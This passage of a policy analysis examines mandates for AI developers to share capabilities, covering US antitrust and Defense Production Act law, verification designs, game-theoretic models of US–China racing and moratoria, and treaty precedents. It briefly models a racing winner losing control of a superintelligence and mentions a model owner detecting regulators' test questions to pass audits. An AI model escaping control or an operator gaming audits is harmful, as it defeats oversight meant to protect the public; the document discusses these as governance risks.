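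The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection against antitrust claims. Courts must weigh a research venture's benefits against its harms instead of treating it as automatically illegal, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual harm, rather than three times that amount. A compulsory scheme would need a clearer exemption, because courts are reluctant to infer that another federal law overrides antitrust law. Congress could exempt exchanges of the required material while leaving agreements on prices, release dates or research budgets illegal.

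The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, might let a president act without waiting for a new mandate. It allows the government to put defence orders ahead of other customers' and to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. It also gives companies a legal defence against antitrust claims when they join government-approved voluntary agreements.

The AI Futures Project mentions the Defense Production Act as a possible way to control the supply of computing power. A president could plausibly use it to reserve computing time for a defence project. Using it to force Anthropic to teach OpenAI its training methods for commercial use would be much less plausible, even though the act's definition of materials includes some related technical information. Recent uses have often involved funding instead of orders. In October 2026, for instance, the Trump administration planned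 to use loans and purchase commitments to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

The act's future is also too uncertain to support a sharing mandate meant to last for years. Congress renewed its expiring provisions for five years in 2014 and six in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but has recently relied on much shorter extensions. A draft funding bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would move the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that a funding law running to 11 December took effect in early September. If that law kept the draft's wording, the act will need another extension by then. A longer-term renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, reached the full House in April.

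### Transferring weights, providing access or renting out chips

The choice of design largely determines how much of this a regulator would have to deal with.

| Design | Verifiability | Owner's incentive to invest | Exposure abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of weights | Good for registered models, poor for the methods behind them | Weakest, because competitors can offer the same model | Highest, because the owner can't take copies back |
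| Access on the owner's servers | Good for quality of service, poor for unreleased models | Stronger if the owner can charge more than its running costs | Moderate, mainly through distillation |
| Allocation of computing time | Best, because inspectors can measure chips and hours | Strong for methods, weaker for new data centres | Lowest for know-how, though foreign firms may pose as domestic tenants |

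An inspector could verify a transfer of weights by comparing digital fingerprints of the recipient's file and the one on the owner's servers. The fingerprints would match only if the files were identical. A match would not prove that the owner had no better model, but a register of large training runs would make such a model harder to hide. The main objection to this design is that it raises the risk of theft.

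If competitors use a model on its owner's servers, a regulator could check whether they get worse service by sending the same test questions through a competitor's account and an ordinary customer's. If 80% of the answers were correct on the ordinary account and 76% on the competitor's, chance could easily explain the gap with 100 questions per account, but almost certainly not with 10,000. The owner might detect the test questions and answer them properly, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and cut emissions during them, so the regulator would have to make the questions look like normal use.

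If a model's owner can charge a competitor only the marginal cost of answering questions, the competitor can resell the model without contributing to the cost of training it. A higher price protects the owner's investment but gives the owner more of an advantage over its competitors.

Sharing of computing time is the easiest to check but might do little to calm the domestic race. Suppose two companies have 60 and 40 units of computing power and each must rent a tenth of its chips to the other. They end up with 58 and 42 units, and at r = 1 the larger company's chance of winning falls only from 60% to 58%. Sharing capabilities at a rate of one half would lower it to 53%. To have the same effect, each company would have to rent about a third of its chips to the other.

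Access to models on the owner's servers therefore looks like the best compromise for a mandate meant to affect capabilities. The owner could cut off a recipient that leaked, and the regulator could test the service without seeing the weights. But the mandate would have to cover internal models as well as released ones, or the companies would still compete over the internal models, which matter most.

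## National, allied and multilateral mandates

Even a well-enforced national sharing mandate would not commit rivals abroad to anything in return, so only the country that imposed it would suffer from any resulting leaks or slowdown. If rival states accepted similar duties, they would face these harms too, and technology that crossed the border could be part of an agreed exchange instead of a loss.

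States could agree to share AI technology, to slow its development, or to do both. The argument for a domestic mandate is that sharing would slow developers down, but two countries that pooled their research might both speed up. States could also agree to a moratorium without exchanging any technology.

### One country, an alliance or both rivals

The earlier two-country example can show how much a mandate's scope matters. Country A's developers achieve 100 and country B's achieve 60, a fifth of A's capability leaks to B, and R is 2. Suppose a mandate halves what a country's own developers achieve, as happens in the fixed-prize model when the sharing rate is one half.

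| Who adopts the mandate | A's capability | B's capability | A's chance of winning | Effective interstate decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 80 | 61% | 1.5 |
| A alone | 50 | 70 | 34% | 1.7 |
| A, with allies that add 20 | 70 | 74 | 47% | 1.6 |
| A and B, each sharing only at home | 50 | 40 | 61% | 1.5 |
| A and B, also exchanging half of their work | 65 | 55 | 58% | 0.6 |

If B adopts the same mandate, both countries slow down together, so A's chance returns to 61%. If the two countries exchange half of their work across the border, instead of work leaking only one way, A's chance falls by about three percentage points. But an extra 1% of spending then improves either country's odds by only 0.6%, so neither government gains much by outspending the other.

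If both countries pooled their labs' research, luck would average out, which could multiply decisiveness by about 1.3. Effective decisiveness would then rise from 1.5 to about 2 with sharing only at home, but would still be only about 0.8 with exchange across the border. Domestic mandates in both countries could therefore make the race between them more decisive than a mandate in only one, unless the countries also shared with each other.

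The allies in the table raise A's chance to only 47%. To restore it to 61%, they would have to add 50, as much as A's own developers achieve under the mandate. America's allies contribute more to AI through chips and chipmaking machines than through frontier models. Sharing with more recipients would also increase leaks, and if the leakage rate doubled to 0.4, A's chance with these allies would fall to 39%.

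Allies could help more with enforcement. If Britain had the same law, an American developer would gain less by moving its research to London, and British inspectors could enter the laboratory there. Allied governments could also agree on security standards and a list of approved recipients.

Checking compliance would be much harder between the United States and China. AI Futures Project points out that verification between states has to withstand governments, which are better able than companies to tamper with equipment or get physical access to it. The two countries would also have to agree on auditors. But the group thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades, whereas the United States could gain about a year at most by slowing down alone.

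The table may exaggerate the disadvantage of acting alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. It concludes that limits on American developers' computing power or research methods would erase a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

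In the example, if 50 of B's 80 came from A instead of 20, a mandate that halved A's capability would lower A's chance to 45% rather than 34%. A could also drop the mandate if B came too close. Acting alone would still put A at some disadvantage, but perhaps not so much that A would need B's agreement first.

### A bargain between leader and laggard

The leading state and the one behind it can make different promises. In Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader offers to share its discoveries in return for the laggard's restraint. Their paper is a preliminary draft and doesn't seem to have been published in a journal.

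Two states begin with different amounts of AI knowledge, and the game then repeats the same steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. If a discovery produces transformative AI, the race ends. Nobody knows beforehand how many discoveries this will take.
4. If the race goes on, the state that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge to give the other.

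Each piece of knowledge brings a benefit in every later period. The states split the benefit of what both know, while the leader keeps all the benefit of what only it knows. The first state to reach transformative AI gains permanently, and the other suffers a permanent loss.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it shares one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard starts researching, the pact ends permanently and competition resumes. The leader benefits because it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gains more and more knowledge without paying for research. Both have fewer accidents because the leader has already tested what it shares.

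The pact does not need a court to enforce it, because the laggard can always start racing again. The leader has to take that threat seriously because the gap between them never grows.

### When the gap has to be in the middle

In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the pact works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard won't give up because it has too good a chance of overtaking. If the leader is three or more ahead, it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

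In the example, the leader's choice depends partly on how far behind the laggard is. A leader that shares a discovery loses 0.45 in every later period, which is worth about 9 today. Withholding it would start a race, but if the laggard were too far behind to win, the leader would lose less than 3 from the resulting accidents. A laggard close behind is more of a threat because it might win, and the leader would then lose 5 in every later period.

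The gap between the leader and the laggard doesn't always have to be moderate. If ordinary AI advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will drop out without being offered anything. If they are worth a great deal, the leader won't share them, however large or small the gap is.

The middle gap matters when ordinary advances are fairly valuable and the stakes of the final breakthrough are high. If losing the race in the example reduced the loser's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the leader would refuse the pact at every gap. Higher stakes can therefore make an agreement possible, because they give the leader more reason to keep the laggard out of the race.

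Money can be a poor substitute for technology. If the leader paid the laggard to stop researching, the gap would widen with each new discovery until the laggard was too far behind to threaten anyone, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing before it happened. The leader would expect that and might never begin to pay. A single large payment wouldn't help, since the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

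Payments work for some parameter values in the model, including some for which sharing fails. They are most likely to fail when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. Selling the laggard access to an AI model without revealing how it works would probably have the same weakness as cash, because the laggard would fall further behind while it depended on the leader's servers.

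### If neither state can see everything

Stafford and Trager also consider a laggard that can do research in secret. It can't openly use what it discovers, and an accident would reveal the research. The pact still works in some cases, such as when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents would be very harmful, because secret research then isn't worthwhile.

In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader promises to hand over one discovery at regular intervals. An unlucky leader may run out of discoveries to share. The laggard can't tell this from cheating, so the pact can collapse even when both states are honest.

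In each version, only one state cannot monitor the other. Two governments that distrusted each other would have both problems. Stafford and Trager argue that a leader could probably hide only discoveries it did not sell, which limits what it gains by hiding them. This limit is less reassuring for AI than for most technologies, because a company can profit from an unreleased model by using it to develop the next one.

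It is also unclear whether the gap between the United States and China is the right size for such a pact, because the model measures the gap in discoveries and the available estimates are in months. Under the pact, China would have to abandon the most advanced AI while American developers continued at full speed. And if ChinaTalk is right, Chinese developers already get much of the benefit of American research without promising anything. The United States would have more to offer if it first reduced these leaks.

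### When both states would rather stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines when states would pause without payment or exchange. In its model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the resulting superintelligence, which would be catastrophic for both states. A state that pauses avoids this risk but moves more slowly.

A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. If C is 4, catastrophe is as bad as four safe victories are good. Let s be the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85 here), σ the technological uncertainty, and q the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state will pause if its rival also pauses when

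C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B)) q / (1 − s) − 1, where B = (1 − s)/σ

It will pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1) q / (1 − s) − 1

If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, a state that races while its rival has paused multiplies its odds by about 4.5. The conditions then give the following results.

| Front-runner's chance if both pause | Both race | Both racing and both pausing are stable | Both pause |
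|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | C above 4.3 |
| 95% | Never | Never | C above 3.9 |

When the front-runner's chance is 95% and C is below 3.9, the front-runner pauses but the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

Diplomacy matters most in the third column, where each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so. This range is widest when the two states are equal. If leaks from a domestic mandate let B catch up with A, a mutual pause would become possible at a lower value of C, but the states would need more trust to achieve it.

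A smaller prize also makes a pause easier. If W falls to 0.7, two equal states can sustain one once C reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. In Stafford and Trager's example, by contrast, higher stakes helped because they made the leader willing to compensate the laggard for restraint. The moratorium model has no such compensation, so a larger prize only makes racing more tempting.

The model, which has not been peer-reviewed, treats the decision as a single choice between racing and pausing. A real moratorium would have to last for years, with each government unsure whether the other was still complying.

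Nobody can measure C either, and the model depends on how high governments believe it is. The paper cites opinion polls, expert statements and the AI safety summits of 2023 and 2024 as evidence that their estimate is rising. But governments may worry more about AI and still fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe.

### Three attempts to govern technology by treaty

Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons and can get help with civil nuclear technology. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of weapons technology. Other countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear-armed and other states. American intelligence had thought several of these countries could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers added guarantees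 about civil technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped keep the number low, though American protection also gave many allies less reason to want a bomb. Some studies find that countries that receive civil nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, but one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* mentions critics who think sharing peaceful nuclear technology has done more harm than good.

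Nuclear inspectors can track uranium and plutonium, but AI has no equally clear boundary between peaceful and dangerous uses. Better reasoning can help a model both repair software and attack it. An AI treaty might therefore have to base its limits on the size of training runs.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 went further by calling for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. Bernard Baruch proposed it on behalf of the United States, which was still the only country with the bomb. The authority would carry out inspections, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining,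 but it never took effect.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, conclude from this period that even radical plans can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival. Support was not enough, because the state that was behind had to accept inspection while the leader still had its weapons. Stafford and Trager's pact avoids this difficulty by making exchanges small and repeated, so either state can stop if the other does.

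The closest thing to an international sharing mandate was in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It required companies that mined the deep seabed to make their technology available to the Enterprise, a mining company belonging to the convention's seabed authority, if the Enterprise couldn't buy equivalent technology on the open market. The companies would get fair commercial terms, but they might have to equip a competitor. Some developing countries could benefit from the same duty.

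The United States refused to sign the convention, and Britain and West Germany also stayed out. A 1994 agreement removed the duty. Under it, the Enterprise and developing countries would look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures, and if that failed, the authority could ask companies and their governments to cooperate. Britain and Germany later joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it.

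The sharing duty was only one of the obstacles, since the 1994 agreement also changed the voting rules and ended limits on production. Nobody learned whether the duty would have worked, because commercial mining had not begun. But the industrial countries had little reason to accept it, because the recipients were not giving up mining programmes that those countries feared. An AI treaty that gave every country a right to the best models would face the same problem unless the recipients promised something that the leading states wanted.

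### What Amodei proposes

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposes starting with outside evaluators in the companies, then coordination in democratic countries, and finally global cooperation.

In November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and the government could block models it considered unsafe. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. None of these measures would require companies to share their capabilities.

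Amodei still opposes a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning superintelligent AI.

Starting with democracies makes agreement easier but leaves out China, the rival that worries Amodei most. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that coordination among democracies was meant to keep their country behind, especially if those democracies also restricted its supply of chips.

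### Plan A

Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is the proposal closest to a multilateral sharing mandate. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, and in it the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2040 plan, told Rodriguez and Cox that the first of its four principles is to buy time and the second is total research transparency. Companies would publish their AI research, including better algorithms, so the two countries could see each other's work. *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* explains that governments and auditors would also track large movements of chips and monitor big data centres. Companies could keep offering existing models to customers but would face restrictions on dangerous new training runs.

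Plan A combines sharing research with slowing AI development. Publication reduces what a company or country can gain by getting ahead, and limits on training keep the pooled research from speeding everyone up. Plan A also removes the need to keep shared research within one country, because China would be entitled to see it and would have to publish its own.

The two countries would not immediately become equal. Some know-how is hard to pass on, such as large collections of training exercises or software designed around particular chips. The United States would also keep its larger supply of computing power, subject to any limits in the deal.

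One danger of a long slowdown is that countries could accumulate chips they weren't using to develop AI, then use them all at once if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction to deter either country from breaking the deal. Domestic slowdowns have less need for such a deterrent because they probably wouldn't last as long.

### What the United States and China have agreed

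The two governments have so far agreed to much less. In September they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the leaders' next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. This sharing would be modest and limited to safety.

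Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result, as Bessent described it, was an agreement that military AI decisions should involve humans (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) describes a broader agreement on safety, but Bessent's account is more specific and came from a member of the American government.

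A promise about military decisions would be hard to verify, because a weapon can look the same from outside whether or not a person has to approve each attack. It also does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

A larger agreement would face political resistance. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would stifle the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for open-source AI and international cooperation, and warned that unequal access could create new injustices. That position favours sharing but doesn't commit China to slowing down. It would also suit a country that is behind, although Chinese officials' recent worries about openness suggest their support for sharing may be limited.

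The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the United States and China still disagree over chips and export controls. Washington wants to preserve its lead in computing power, while Beijing is unlikely to accept permanent limits that keep it behind. An agreement to share research while leaving chip controls in place would benefit China and preserve the main American advantage, so it might be easier to reach than one that also covered chips.

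### Cheating, relative gains and dangerous knowledge

An agreement can tolerate some cheating, as long as neither state could cheat enough to change the outcome before the other noticed. Stafford and Trager suggest that a little cheating might even help, because a lagging state would be more willing to sign if it could do some secret research. As with a domestic mandate, inspectors would have more trouble enforcing a promise to share every discovery than a limit on large training runs.

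A leader may also refuse to share a general-purpose technology because it fears that the laggard will gain more. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022) models this refusal in a setting where both sides divide their resources between production and arms. This fear would apply especially to AI, because an AI system that improves Chinese factories could also help design Chinese weapons.

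The more dangerous the race is, the less the fear justifies refusal. In the two-country example, exchanging half of their work lowers A's chance of winning from 61% to 58%. If A cares only about winning safely and the exchange removes all danger of catastrophe, A gains if the risk from racing is above about 4%. If the countries shared everything and ended up equal, the risk would have to exceed 18%. Both thresholds would be higher if the agreement left some danger in place. Real governments would disagree about the size of the risk, and those that thought it small would have little reason to give up an advantage.

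Sharing with a rival government is less dangerous than sharing with everyone. If two states published all their AI research, criminals and smaller states could use it too. The states could keep the most hazardous findings in a closed archive, though this would reduce outside scrutiny.

Publication could also weaken chip monitoring. Suppose that every year, published methods halved the computing power needed to train a given model. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would need about 3,100 after five years, few enough that inspectors might miss them. Plan A tries to reduce this problem by slowing the development of better algorithms and getting most progress from larger training runs, which are easier to detect.

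Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go further, proposing a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both dangerous AI research and the scale of training, while people kept using current, safe AI applications. Restricting this research would leave states with fewer hazardous findings to spread. But a country that was behind could no longer expect a steady supply of the leader's discoveries in return for accepting the restrictions, so its main reason to accept them would have to be fear of a catastrophe.
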